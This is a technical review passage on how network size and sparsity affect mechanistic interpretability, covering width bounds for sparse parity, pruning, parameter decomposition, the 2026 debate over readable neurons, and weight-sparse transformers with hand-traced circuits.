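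Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026), in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, calculated how large this gap can be for a task called sparse parity. Each input is a list of D numbers, all either 1 or −1, and the label is the product of k of them. The network has to learn which k. After that, it needs only a few neurons (a number proportional to k), however long the list is. Learning the right positions is hard because the values at all but one of them give no information about the label.

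In this idealised model of training, the network receives each gradient with an error of up to τ. Apart from logarithmic factors, the width it needs at the start is proportional to

D^(k−1) × τ²

With k = 3 and the same τ, doubling the length of the list quadruples the width needed to find the solution but does not change the width needed to represent it. Width here means effective width, roughly the number of distinct functions the neurons compute, so a thousand copies of one neuron count as one. The formula also ignores the signs of the weights.

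A narrow network can still succeed if it trains for longer. Averaging gradients over N fresh examples reduces τ² in proportion to 1/N, so a network a tenth as wide can compensate by training on ten times as many examples. In experiments with k = 3 and lists of 5 to 11 numbers, the total effective width used during training grew roughly with D², as predicted. The theory covers only shallow networks.

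### What narrow networks miss

Another way to avoid large networks would be to train many narrow ones and interpret each one separately. Duzgun, Jelassi and Li (2024), in *How Does Overparameterization Affect Features?*, tested whether a collection of narrow networks learns what a wide one learns. They call the narrow networks "underparameterised", but they mean relative to the wide network, not to the training data.

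One study trained two kinds of image network and a small transformer at several widths. It combined the last-layer activations of enough narrow networks to match the wide network's parameter count, then tried to predict the wide network's activations as weighted sums of these. Networks at half the full width predicted them well. Those at an eighth or a sixteenth did clearly worse than a second wide network with a different random start. The wide network's activations could not fully reproduce the very narrow networks' features either.

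A classifier that used the narrow networks' combined features was also less accurate than one that used the wide network's features. Adding the part of the wide network's features that the narrow networks had missed improved the first classifier, but adding the narrow features that the wide network had missed did not improve the second.

An artificial task shows how this can happen. Each input contains five signals, s₁ to s₅, which are all 1 or −1, and the label is the sign of

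s₁ + s₂ + s₃s₄s₅

A network that uses only s₁ and s₂ can get 75% right. To do better, it has to learn the other three signals together, because any two of them are useless without the third. Three hundred networks with 100 first-layer neurons reached about 74% on test data, while three networks with 10,000 reached 100%. The wide networks started with many neurons that responded to each signal. The narrow ones started with only a few, and these usually switched off before the network had learned all three signals, because training kept pushing weights towards zero.

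Studying a set of narrow networks is no substitute for studying the wide one, because the narrow networks may lack the features that make the wide one more accurate.

### Cutting a network down after training

Since large networks are easier to train, researchers could train one and remove the surplus afterwards. Schoots and colleagues tested whether the surplus is idle. They trained networks of different widths and removed the smallest weights, without retraining, until accuracy fell by 5%. If extra weights did nothing, the number that had to stay would be the same at every width. For networks that classified handwritten digits, it rose steeply:

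| Width (default = 1) | Parameters | Share that had to stay | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 23,920 | 70.6% | 16,900 |
| 0.5 | 125,600 | 50.7% | 63,700 |
| 1 | 266,200 | 43.3% | 115,300 |
| 2 | 592,400 | 39.0% | 231,000 |
| 5 | 1,931,000 | 32.2% | 621,800 |

Even after pruning, the widest network was larger than any of the others had been before pruning. Training evidently spreads a task over many of the available weights. A method that didn't rely on size alone might have removed more, since a weight's size doesn't always reflect its importance. In the split-neuron example with a = ½, both copies have sizeable weights, so pruning by size would keep both.

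Expand-and-Cluster, a method from Martinelli and colleagues, removes such copies. It builds on a 2021 result by Şimşek and colleagues, who showed for a restricted type of network that a student with more hidden neurons than its teacher can match it perfectly only by including every teacher neuron at least once. Martinelli and colleagues extend the analysis to commonly used types of neuron, where any extra neurons are copies that split a teacher neuron's outgoing weight, groups that cancel out, or neurons that contribute something trivial, such as a constant.

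In practice, students never match the teacher perfectly, so the researchers train several and compare them. They group hidden neurons from all the students by how similar their incoming weights are. Neurons that copy the teacher recur across students, while the others vary. The researchers merge each recurring group into a single neuron, discard the rest, and fine-tune the resulting network.

The method recovered 118 of 150 artificial teachers when the students were four times as wide as their teachers, and in 111 of these it found exactly the right number of neurons. It also recovered a 256-neuron network trained on handwritten digits, with less than 1% more neurons than the original. Three pruning methods, including the lottery ticket procedure, could not both reach the right size and closely match the teacher.

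The surplus neurons in these students had hidden the simpler network without destroying it. But the method for recovering it needs students that imitate the teacher almost perfectly, which takes too much computation for large networks. The method also produces a compact set of weights rather than an explanation, and the recovered neurons may still be polysemantic.

### Splitting the weights into mechanisms

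Parameter decomposition leaves the network unchanged and looks for simpler parts in its weights. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) proposed splitting the parameters into components that add up to the original weights. The method aims to make each component as simple as possible and to use as few of them as possible for each input. It recovered the known mechanisms of three toy models, including the superposition model of Elhage and colleagues.

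Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the approach to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The method is called VPD, and Linsefors is one of its authors. It writes each weight matrix W as a sum of very simple pieces:

W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + …

Each piece detects one direction, V, in the incoming activations and writes to one direction, U. A piece can involve many neurons or several attention heads, so it could cover both copies of a split neuron. For any input, the method labels a few pieces as necessary. To check these labels, an adversarial procedure searches for the combination of partial ablations of the other pieces that damages the output most. Training then adjusts the pieces until even the worst combination does little damage.

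Vigouroux and Sharkey developed a version that takes less compute and looks only for the pieces used on chosen inputs (*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, 2026). They applied it to a 12-layer language model that completes the Python phrase "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd". Swapping the output directions of a few pieces made the model give "pd" for numpy and "np" for pandas, with almost no effect on other text. The result is good evidence that the pieces are faithful to the network's computation, because the method had not trained them to allow such swaps.

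Decomposition does not fully solve non-uniqueness. When researchers ran VPD twice on the four-layer model with different random starts, the best-matching pieces had an average similarity of about 0.5, where 1 is a perfect match. Some of this variation is harmless, because a mechanism that needs several pieces can be divided in many ways that add up to the same mechanism.

Redundant mechanisms are a more serious difficulty. Suppose mechanisms A and B can each produce the right answer. The method can label A as necessary and B as unused. Ablating B then leaves the answer correct, so the decomposition passes the method's ablation test, and the preference for fewer components favours leaving B out.

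Vigouroux and Sharkey confirmed that this can happen. They trained a small transformer to copy a number while randomly disabling one of its two attention layers, so each layer learned to do the task alone. The decomposition missed many of the attention components. To look for the same failure in language models, they compared the effect of ablating a piece in the full model with its effect in the extracted circuit. If ablating the piece hurts performance only in the circuit, something outside the circuit is probably acting as a backup. They found preliminary signs of this in a decomposition of how the four-layer model handles CSS, the language for styling web pages, but none in the numpy and pandas case. The test works for only a small fraction of the pieces, so it could easily miss other backups. Someone trying to delete a fact from a model could therefore remove every piece the method finds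 and still leave a working copy.

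## Are larger networks harder to interpret when it is measured?

In theory, either small or large networks could be harder to interpret. A small network may mix features because it has too few dimensions to keep them separate, while a large network's surplus capacity may hold duplicate parts that make its mechanism harder to find. Researchers have therefore tried to measure interpretability directly, in different ways. Some test whether a person or an AI system can describe a single neuron or feature, and others count the parts that a behaviour or prediction depends on. A larger network can do better on one kind of test and worse on the other.

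### Early tests of single neurons

Neurons in language models were hard to interpret in the first large tests. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2023) concluded that the neuron was the wrong unit for understanding a network. Cammarata recalls that the median neuron in the study's small one-layer model scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about what it did. In the same year, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI automated the task in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*. By their most generous measure, about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable.

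The one-layer result shows that even a small language model can have unreadable neurons. The two figures don't establish a trend with size, because the projects used different models and scales.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel compared nine vision models in *Scale alone does not improve mechanistic interpretability in vision models* (2023). Participants saw images that strongly activated a unit and images that hardly activated it, then chose which of two new images would also activate it strongly. The researchers tested 80 units per model and concluded that more capable models were not necessarily more interpretable.

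Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a flaw in this test. Participants could sometimes answer by elimination, working out what the unit did not respond to. To see how much this helped, the researchers replaced the strongly activating images with middling ones, which give almost no clue to what the unit detects. Participants should then have been right half the time, but they were right 60.0% of the time for the model ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32.

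In the original study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. Colin and colleagues say the order reverses against the new baselines, which ResNet-50 beats by 23 points and ViT-B/32 by more than 26. If each gain is divided by the largest gain possible, the two models tie at about 57%. The 2023 scores are therefore too crude to rank models this close together, whatever their size.

### Pointing at features in photographs

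Colin and colleagues designed a test with two tasks, neither of which required a choice between two images. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the last layer of each of six vision transformers. They then showed participants the images that most activated a feature, with heatmaps of where it was active. In one task, participants clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph. In the other, they described the feature in their own words.

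A click on a spot of average activation scores 50, and a click on the most active spot scores 100. Suppose 70% of the photograph is less active than average, and a participant clicks on a spot that is more active than 85% of the photograph. Because 85 is halfway between 70 and 100, the click scores 75. The scale accounts for some features being active in one small spot and others across most of the photograph. The researchers also measured how similar different participants' written descriptions were.

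After excluding participants who failed attention checks and similar tests, they had about 13,400 responses from 377 people:

| Model | Training | Median click score | Agreement between descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | human labels | 80.3 | 0.493 |
| ViT-B | human labels | 86.0 | 0.519 |
| CLIP | images with text | 79.7 | 0.440 |
| DINOv3 | images alone | 79.6 | 0.458 |
| SigLIP | images with text | 71.4 | 0.443 |
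| DINOv2 | images alone | 71.0 | 0.433 |

Only ViT-S and ViT-B allow a comparison of size, because the other four models are as large as ViT-B. ViT-B is twice as wide as ViT-S, but its features were easier to locate, and people agreed more about what they were. A third score, for how well the descriptions fitted the images, was almost the same for both. Individual features were therefore no harder to interpret in the larger network. But its autoencoder had 7,680 features, compared with 3,840 for ViT-S, so a full description of the layer would be about twice as long.

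Training mattered more than this doubling in width. The four models trained without human labels scored 6 to 15 points below ViT-B, which is the same size. The best predictor of a model's scores was how concentrated its features were in small areas of the image. DINOv3, whose training encourages local features, did better than DINOv2.

Colin and colleagues also conclude that interpretability is unrelated to how well a model performs, but six models are too few to establish that. With a sample that small, a correlation must be stronger than about ±0.8 to be statistically significant, and the correlations with performance at image classification and segmentation ranged from −0.48 to −0.77. These results are also consistent with a moderate trade-off between interpretability and performance.

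Participants' confidence was a poor guide. They were most confident about DINOv2, the model on which they clicked least accurately.

### Counting attention heads in six language models

Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, measured how many attention heads a behaviour depends on. He ablated heads one at a time, starting with the most important, until a model's performance on a task had fallen by 80%. A low count means the behaviour depends on a few heads, which makes it easier to locate.

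He used three sizes of Pythia and three of Qwen2.5, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. One task was to finish a sentence with the right name. If Mary and John go shopping together and John gives away a mango, for example, the person who receives it must be Mary. Another task was to continue a random sequence that had appeared earlier in the text, and the last was to recall facts such as the capital of France. The table gives the number of ablations:

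| Model | Choosing a name | Continuing a sequence | Recalling a fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | could not do the task | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 or 8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The paper gives both figures for Qwen2.5-0.5B's recall of facts, one in a table and the other in the text.

Within each family, the number of ablations needed doesn't rise steadily with model size. Qwen2.5-7B has 14 times as many parameters as Qwen2.5-0.5B and needed at most four more ablations on any task. The choice of test questions made a larger difference. Pythia-6.9B needed 93 ablations for facts that all three Pythia models could recall, but only 4 when Venkatesh used every fact that Pythia-6.9B could recall.

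Venkatesh attributes the gap between the families to the design of their attention heads. A head's queries and keys determine which earlier positions it reads, and its values carry the information it moves. Each head in Pythia has its own keys and values. In Qwen2.5, groups of six or seven heads share one set, a design called grouped-query attention that saves memory. He argues that sharing forces a behaviour through a few bottlenecks, and that because most leading models use similar designs, they may be easier to analyse than people assume.

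The six models give weak support for this explanation because they come from only two families. All the Qwen2.5 models use grouped-query attention and none of the Pythia models do, but the families also differ in their training data, tokenizer and training recipe. Venkatesh acknowledges this and says a proper test would need matched models trained with and without grouped-query attention. His fact questions also had a different format for each family.

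The counts may also not be comparable, because removing a shared set of keys and values disrupts every head that uses it. If each ablation in Qwen2.5-1.5B disabled a group of six heads, then six ablations disabled 36, more than the 22 whose removal left Pythia-1.4B unable to continue a sequence. After this correction, the models would still differ in recalling facts, at 6 heads against 50.

In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the critical head for both names and facts was in the first layer. Removing it might spoil the input to later layers, so that the model fails for reasons unrelated to the task. Venkatesh ablated a random head in a middle layer as a control, and performance did not fall. A better control would check whether removing the first-layer head also ruins the model's predictions on ordinary text. If it does, the model relies on that head for text in general, and finding it reveals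 little about how the model recalls a fact.

### The argument over neurons

Counting attention heads shows where a behaviour is, but explaining it also requires parts whose roles people can describe. In October 2026, Cammarata argued that neurons had always been suitable parts, and that poor tools and badly designed networks had made them seem unreadable.

The standard example of a polysemantic neuron is one in InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now says it detects a V shape. According to 高 (2026), in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese trade-press article about Cammarata's essay, pointed fox faces and jets of flame also activate the neuron, and round shapes push its activation below zero. These further cases matter because a person with enough imagination can find something in common between almost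 any two pictures, so a good description should also predict the neuron's response to new pictures.

Researchers had found almost no readable neurons in InceptionV1's last layer. With more recent architectural improvements and better tools, Cammarata rates 99–100% of the neurons in that layer as easily interpretable, with no change in model size or training data. He also trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly readable at every size. A small version might have one neuron for cars, while a large version has neurons for many kinds of car.

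A harsher test reduced one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. 高 reports that all ten neurons were still interpretable, but each detected a wider range of features. One neuron that detected curves and rings replaced ten that had each detected curves at a different angle.

Whether this counts as mixing depends on how the features are described. "Curves and rings" is a natural description, so the neuron appears to represent a single feature, but a later layer can no longer use it to tell one angle from another. The theory of superposition predicts that a layer with too few neurons for its features will combine features that rarely occur together, even unrelated ones, whereas Cammarata's networks combined related ones. However, his evidence on size comes from image classifiers, and he judged what was readable using tools he had helped to develop.

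For language models, he gives a preliminary estimate from Qwen3-32B. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, so he counts each sign separately and calls it a pole. Roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters.

The estimate depends on which activations the analyst considers too weak to count. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. It looks like a neuron for one ship if only the strong activations count, but its subject is vaguer if the weak ones are included. Cammarata says the exact figure isn't very important and that he restored it to the essay because early readers wanted a rough number. The rise from 1.7% in 2023 to 90% in 2026 can't be attributed to size, because the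 models, the tools and the standard for success all changed.

### Testing the descriptions

Cammarata's colleagues at Goodfire followed the essay with a technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The paper studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. The model's MLP layers consist of groups of neurons called experts, and a router chooses a few experts for each token.

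The researchers first tested how many neurons matter at once. In each layer, the chosen experts have 4,096 neurons in total. When the researchers kept only the 320 with the strongest activations (7.8%) and set the others to zero, the model's loss rose by 2.9%. An analyst can therefore largely ignore weak activations, which are often the hardest to describe.

Tigges and colleagues then traced what activated each neuron and how later neurons used its output, and grouped the results into modes, or distinct uses. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. For example, one neuron's main mode was for Colorado, but it also had a rare mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic.

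Finally, AI agents experimented on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. A second model used each description to distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text, and was right 95% of the time. That is an easy comparison, since the description "Colorado" would separate passages about Colorado from random ones even if the neuron responded only to the state's ski resorts.

A harder test was to predict the neuron's activation on each token from the description alone, and replace the real values in the model with the predictions. The descriptions recovered 73% of the restorable damage from ablating the neuron, though this result covers only strong activations. For example, if ablation raised the loss by 1 unit and such a replacement could restore at most 0.8, the descriptions would recover about 0.58 units. The agents could also use a description to write text that activated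 the neuron more than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, objects that such results depend on the texts in the test. The pseudonymous writer asks for harder ones, including nonsense, patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, and prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. A simple standard would be whether the explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. Interpretability is most useful for behaviour that nobody expected, and familiar text contains little of it.

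Another way to describe a neuron is by its output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, point out that a neuron always adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream. With an activation of 2 it adds twice the vector, and with an activation of −1 it subtracts the vector. This is why the neuron that adds "John" has the same effect in answers to two unrelated questions.

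Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. If each layer instead used its own code, an analyst would have to learn a new one for every layer of a deep model.

They or an AI agent also selected neurons to detect harmful text. These neurons worked better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding a neuron's vector to the residual stream changed a model's behaviour about as effectively as adding a vector trained for the purpose. These results about open models are useful, but neither they nor Goodfire's tests compare small models with large ones.

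### How many neurons does one prediction need?

A reply to Goodfire made that comparison at the end of November. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. The pseudonymous researchers used Goodfire's 2.9% rise in loss as a fixed limit and measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token to stay within it.

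In Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, the share of neurons fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The other three families of dense models, which use all their neurons on every token, followed the same pattern:

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Growth in parameters | Growth in neurons needed |
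|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 100-fold | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 23-fold | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 7-fold | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 4-fold | 1.4-fold |

The number of neurons needed grew more slowly than the number of parameters in every family. Size wasn't the only influence, since the 2-billion-parameter Granite model needed more neurons than the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. If a family's models share a training set, the larger ones also have more parameters per training token, and these measurements can't separate the effect of that ratio from the effect of size.

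The counts are probably higher than necessary. Ranking neurons by the strength of their activations is quick, but a strongly active neuron may have little effect on the output, so a better ranking might produce lower counts. The fixed percentage may also be stricter for large models. If a small model has a loss of 3 and a large one has a loss of 2, a 2.9% rise allows the small model an increase of 0.087 and the large one only 0.058. This difference could explain part of the growth in the table.

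Goodfire's 7.8% leaves out the shared expert, a group of neurons that is active on every token. In the reply, inneratom-ai included these neurons and found that Goodfire's rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. When all the neurons are ranked together, the model needs 12% to stay within the same budget.

Neurons in mixture-of-experts models can also look more selective than they are. An expert receives only the tokens the router sends it, so its neurons may seem to specialise because the router has already sorted the text. In two such models, the researchers replaced the router's groups with groups from a standard clustering algorithm, and the neurons looked almost as selective. They haven't run this check on the model that Goodfire studied, where the router's choice depends much less on the token's identity.

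The reply doesn't test whether neurons have one main function. A model could need 286,000 neurons to make a prediction, and each could still have a good description. The researchers plan a separate study of Cammarata's 90% estimate.

### Clearer parts, harder whole

Both sides of this debate can be right, because they measure different quantities. Suppose descriptions were correct for 80% of the neurons in the smallest Gemma 3 model and 98% of those in the largest. The larger model's neurons would be much easier to interpret one by one. But among the neurons needed for a single token, 2,800 would have a wrong description in the small model and about 5,700 in the large one. The error rate would have to fall by a factor of 20 to keep the number of errors the same.

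Cammarata's own figures lead to a similar result. He estimates that 2–4% of the poles in a larger related model are not understood. If the same share of neurons in Qwen3-14B were not understood, the 187,000 neurons needed for one token would include between 3,700 and 7,500 that nobody could explain.

Even perfect descriptions would take time to read. At ten seconds each, a person would need 39 hours to read 14,000 descriptions and 33 days without a break to read 286,000. AI agents can read faster, so this limit matters less if people are willing to rely on an explanation that no person has fully checked.

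A list of descriptions also leaves out how the neurons work together. There are about 98 million possible pairs among 14,000 neurons and about 41 billion among 286,000. Most pairs probably have no important connection, but researchers have to find out which ones do. This helps explain how Cammarata can call most neurons in top models readable while Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, says researchers understand less than 0.01% of those models' inner workings. Newsroom America (2026), in a news report on the essay, gives Hilton's figure and an objection from Chris Potts of Stanford University that the essay is little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems easier.

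Even a large model's behaviour on a narrow task may have a short explanation. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between singular and plural verbs, as in "The parents are" and "The parent is". They estimated each neuron's influence on the choice, kept the most influential neurons, and set the others to their average activations. Keeping about 200 neurons preserved almost all of the model's preference for the right verb. Earlier comparisons had favoured sparse autoencoders partly because researchers used the output of the whole MLP layer, which gave circuits about 100 times larger than the activations of individual neurons did.

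The counts of 200 neurons and hundreds of thousands differ mostly because the two experiments tested different things. The sentences in the 200-neuron experiment followed a few templates, and average activations preserve whatever those sentences have in common, such as the fact that a verb comes next. The 200 neurons therefore only have to account for the choice between two forms of that verb. In the test on 23 models, the neurons had to support the model's whole prediction on ordinary text, and the researchers set the other neurons to zero.

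A person who wants to correct one known behaviour can therefore benefit from a large model's clearer neurons without interpreting the others. Showing that a model has no dangerous behaviour is much harder, because the neurons responsible could be among the thousands nobody has explained, or could have harmless descriptions and cause damage only in combination.

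## Can a large network have readable circuits?

Researchers can train a network with many neurons but limit how many are active at once, or how many connections each one has. The network then has room to give features their own neurons, and the limits make it harder for training to spread a feature over many of them.

Anthropic researchers tried a mild version of this in 2022. They replaced the function that MLP neurons apply to their inputs with a softmax linear unit:

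output = x × softmax(x)

Softmax turns a layer's values into positive shares that add up to 1, and the largest value gets the largest share. Each value is then multiplied by its share. If four neurons have values of 4, 1, 1 and 1, their outputs are about 3.5, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.04. A strongly active neuron therefore suppresses the others, which discourages spreading a feature over many neurons.

Raters examined 600 neurons from models with one to 64 layers, without knowing which models used the new function. They could quickly guess the role of 35% of neurons in ordinary models and 60% in models with the new function. The function alone made models perform like ordinary ones 30–50% smaller, but an extra step that rescaled the activations recovered the lost performance. However, rescaling also magnifies weak activations that the function has suppressed. The researchers suspected that some features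 survived in these weak activations and had become even harder to find.

### Keeping one weight in a thousand

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, restricted the connections instead. An ordinary MLP neuron reads from and writes to every entry of the residual stream. In their weight-sparse models, nearly all of these connections have zero weight. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a summary for general readers, describes the aim as a network with many more neurons, each with only a few dozen connections.

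After each training update, the computer performs an extra step: it keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. Suppose a matrix has four weights and only two can be nonzero. If an update produces 0.80, −0.31, 0.05 and 0.02, the matrix becomes 0.80, −0.31, 0 and 0. Weights at zero still receive updates, so they can become nonzero again. If the second weight later shrinks to −0.04 and an update moves the third from 0 to 0.06, the computer keeps the third and sets the second to zero.

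The network starts out dense, and the number of weights it may keep falls gradually, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remains. The researchers also keep only the largest quarter of the activations at most points in the network. They leave one part dense, a table with a score for every pair of current and next tokens. Its entries are easy to interpret, and because of it the sparse weights don't need to store which token usually follows which.

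These models are wide, but few of their parameters are nonzero. Most have eight layers and a residual stream with 2,048 entries, and those in the main comparison have between 0.9 and 14.8 million nonzero parameters. Their training data is Python code generated by earlier OpenAI models. The full dataset has 35 billion tokens, so the models have far too few nonzero parameters to fit it exactly.

### How small is a circuit?

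To measure interpretability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which a model must choose between two ways of continuing a piece of Python code. For example, it may have to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark, or decide whether a variable holds a string or a set. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the model that could do it.

They divided the model into nodes. A node is one neuron, one channel of an attention head, or one place where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. Each node gets an adjustable number between −1 and 1, which acts as a switch. If the number is positive, the node stays. Otherwise, its activation is fixed at its average over the training data. The computer then adjusts the switches to minimise

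task loss + k × number of nodes kept

where k sets how strongly the search favours small circuits. A tiny change in a switch's number usually has no effect, because the switch stays on or off, so gradient descent would have nothing to follow. The researchers get around this by using the slope of a smooth curve in place of the switch when they calculate the updates. The search normally aims for a task loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

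The interpretability score is the geometric mean number of edges across the 20 tasks. Circuits in a sparse model were about one-sixteenth the size of those in a dense model with the same loss on ordinary code. Deleting a circuit's nodes from the full model badly damaged the model's performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

However, counting edges favours sparse models, because the search removes nodes but never single edges. If it keeps 20 channels that feed 20 neurons in a dense model, it also keeps all 400 weights between them, even if most don't matter. Circuit size is also a poor measure of whether a person can understand the nodes, and Gao and colleagues call it only a proxy. They also tested whether each node in a circuit could be reduced to two values, "on" and "off", without harming performance. Among models of the same total size, this worked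 better in those with more nonzero weights, the opposite of the trend for circuit size.

### Closing a quotation with 12 nodes

The researchers also studied three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. The clearest one closes strings. In Python, a string that opens with a double quotation mark must end with one, and the same goes for single marks. The circuit has 12 nodes and nine edges, and it works as follows:

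1. The opening mark's token writes to the residual stream, using different channels for single and double marks.
2. In the first MLP layer, one neuron becomes positive for either mark, so it detects quotations. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it records the type.
3. At the end of the string, an attention head in a later layer looks for the position where the detector is active, and copies the type from there.
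4. A positive value raises the score of the double mark, and a negative one raises the score of the single mark.

Suppose the head puts 90% of its attention on the opening mark, where the type neuron has a value of +1. The neuron's value is zero at the other positions, so the words inside the string don't affect the output. The head then outputs +0.9, and the model closes the string with a double mark. If the value at the opening mark were −1, the head would output −0.9 and the model would choose a single mark.

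The two neurons and the two attention channels have 41 edges in total, including the nine in the circuit. The researchers think that, with so few edges, someone could find this circuit by following the connections, without knowing the task in advance. But not all of the circuit's nodes have a single meaning on ordinary code.

The circuit for tracking a variable's type is more complicated. If the code contains `current = set()`, one attention head copies the name "current" to the position of `set()`. When "current" appears again, another head uses the name to find that position and copies the type from it. The channels involved have 100 edges. In a third circuit, which counts brackets, the main channels have 283 edges, and parts left out of the simplified description have another 1,217. The researchers doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without examples of the task.

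### Why a wider network can be easier to read

If the total number of parameters stays the same, making a model sparser gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Gao and colleagues improved both the circuits and the predictions by making the model wider, which adds parameters, while keeping the number of nonzero parameters fixed.

Circuits shrink because the same number of connections is spread over more neurons. If 1,000 neurons have 20 incoming connections each, 2,000 neurons can have only ten each. Predictions improve because the connections can be arranged in more ways. There are six ways to place two nonzero weights in a matrix with four positions, but 120 ways in a matrix with 16. A wider network can also represent everything a narrow one can, because it can leave its extra neurons unused.

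This result doesn't show that width alone makes a network readable. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, separated the two effects by limiting the number of active neurons instead of the number of weights. They trained five-layer models on short children's stories. In their main sparse model, each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons but uses only the eight most active on each token. They then had a language model describe 100 neurons and use the descriptions to tell which new passages would activate them:

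| Model | Neurons per MLP layer | Accuracy of descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow, dense | 256 | 56.5% |
| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | 60.5% |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | 66.7% |
| Sparse, eight neurons active | 8,192 | 86.6% |

Guessing would score 50%. Making the dense model 32 times wider raised accuracy by about 10 points, and limiting activity at that width raised it by another 20. The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons as a dense one to predict equally well. Width is therefore useful mainly because it makes up for the performance that sparsity costs. Korznikov and colleagues fitted a formula to 35 models of different widths and sparsity:

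loss = 1.696 × width^−0.038 × (active neurons)^−0.015

Cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to eight raises the loss, but by this formula, making the network 2.3 times wider would offset the increase. The formula comes from very small models, so it may not hold for larger ones.

The researchers also trained a narrower dense layer to imitate a sparse one. Each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the sparse neurons. The crowding that Elhage and colleagues saw with five invented features therefore also appears when a layer trained on real text has to fit into fewer neurons.

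### The cost of sparse weights

A weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as a dense one of similar ability, both to train and to run. One reason is that graphics chips get most of their speed from units that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, and scattered nonzero weights leave these blocks filled mostly with zeros. On Nvidia's H100, these units are about 16 times faster than the rest of the chip, which can handle scattered weights more easily.

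Training adds to the computation, because the computer has to calculate updates even for weights at zero, in case one becomes nonzero again. Gao and colleagues expect better software and training methods to help, but they think this kind of sparse model will probably never be as efficient as a dense one. They don't expect to train a leading model this way.

They also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, still lists this as a challenge. LongCat, the open model described earlier, uses about 48 billion parameters on each token, roughly a thousand times the size at which they had trouble.

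More training improved the sparse models' predictions but generally made their circuits larger. Even in the existing models, complex tasks often involve concepts spread over several nodes that are also used for other things. This may be because a little superposition is useful, or because the models are still too narrow. Their widest layers have thousands of neurons, while sparse autoencoders can have millions of features.

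### Do dense networks work the same way?

If training a large sparse model is impractical, small ones are most useful when they help explain dense models. Gao and colleagues used the bracket-counting circuit to test this. The task is to close a list with one bracket, or with two if it is inside another list. One attention head detects opening brackets and averages over all the tokens so far, so more opening brackets give a higher average. A later head then checks whether the average is high enough for two closing brackets.

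An average depends on length as well as on the number of brackets. One opening bracket among ten tokens gives 0.1, and two give 0.2, so a cut-off of 0.15 would separate them. But two brackets among 40 tokens give only 0.05, so the model should misclassify a long nested list as flat.

It did, and the errors varied with the strength of the channel that carries the average. The researchers also made the model wrongly close a flat list with two brackets by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before it. These tests are stronger evidence than circuit size because they used the full model on inputs unlike those the researchers used to find the circuit.

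Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake on long lists. They may also count brackets by averaging, but a different method could fail on long lists too, so the shared error doesn't show that they share a circuit. Sparse and dense models also tended to predict the same tokens poorly, about as consistently as two dense models trained from different random starts.

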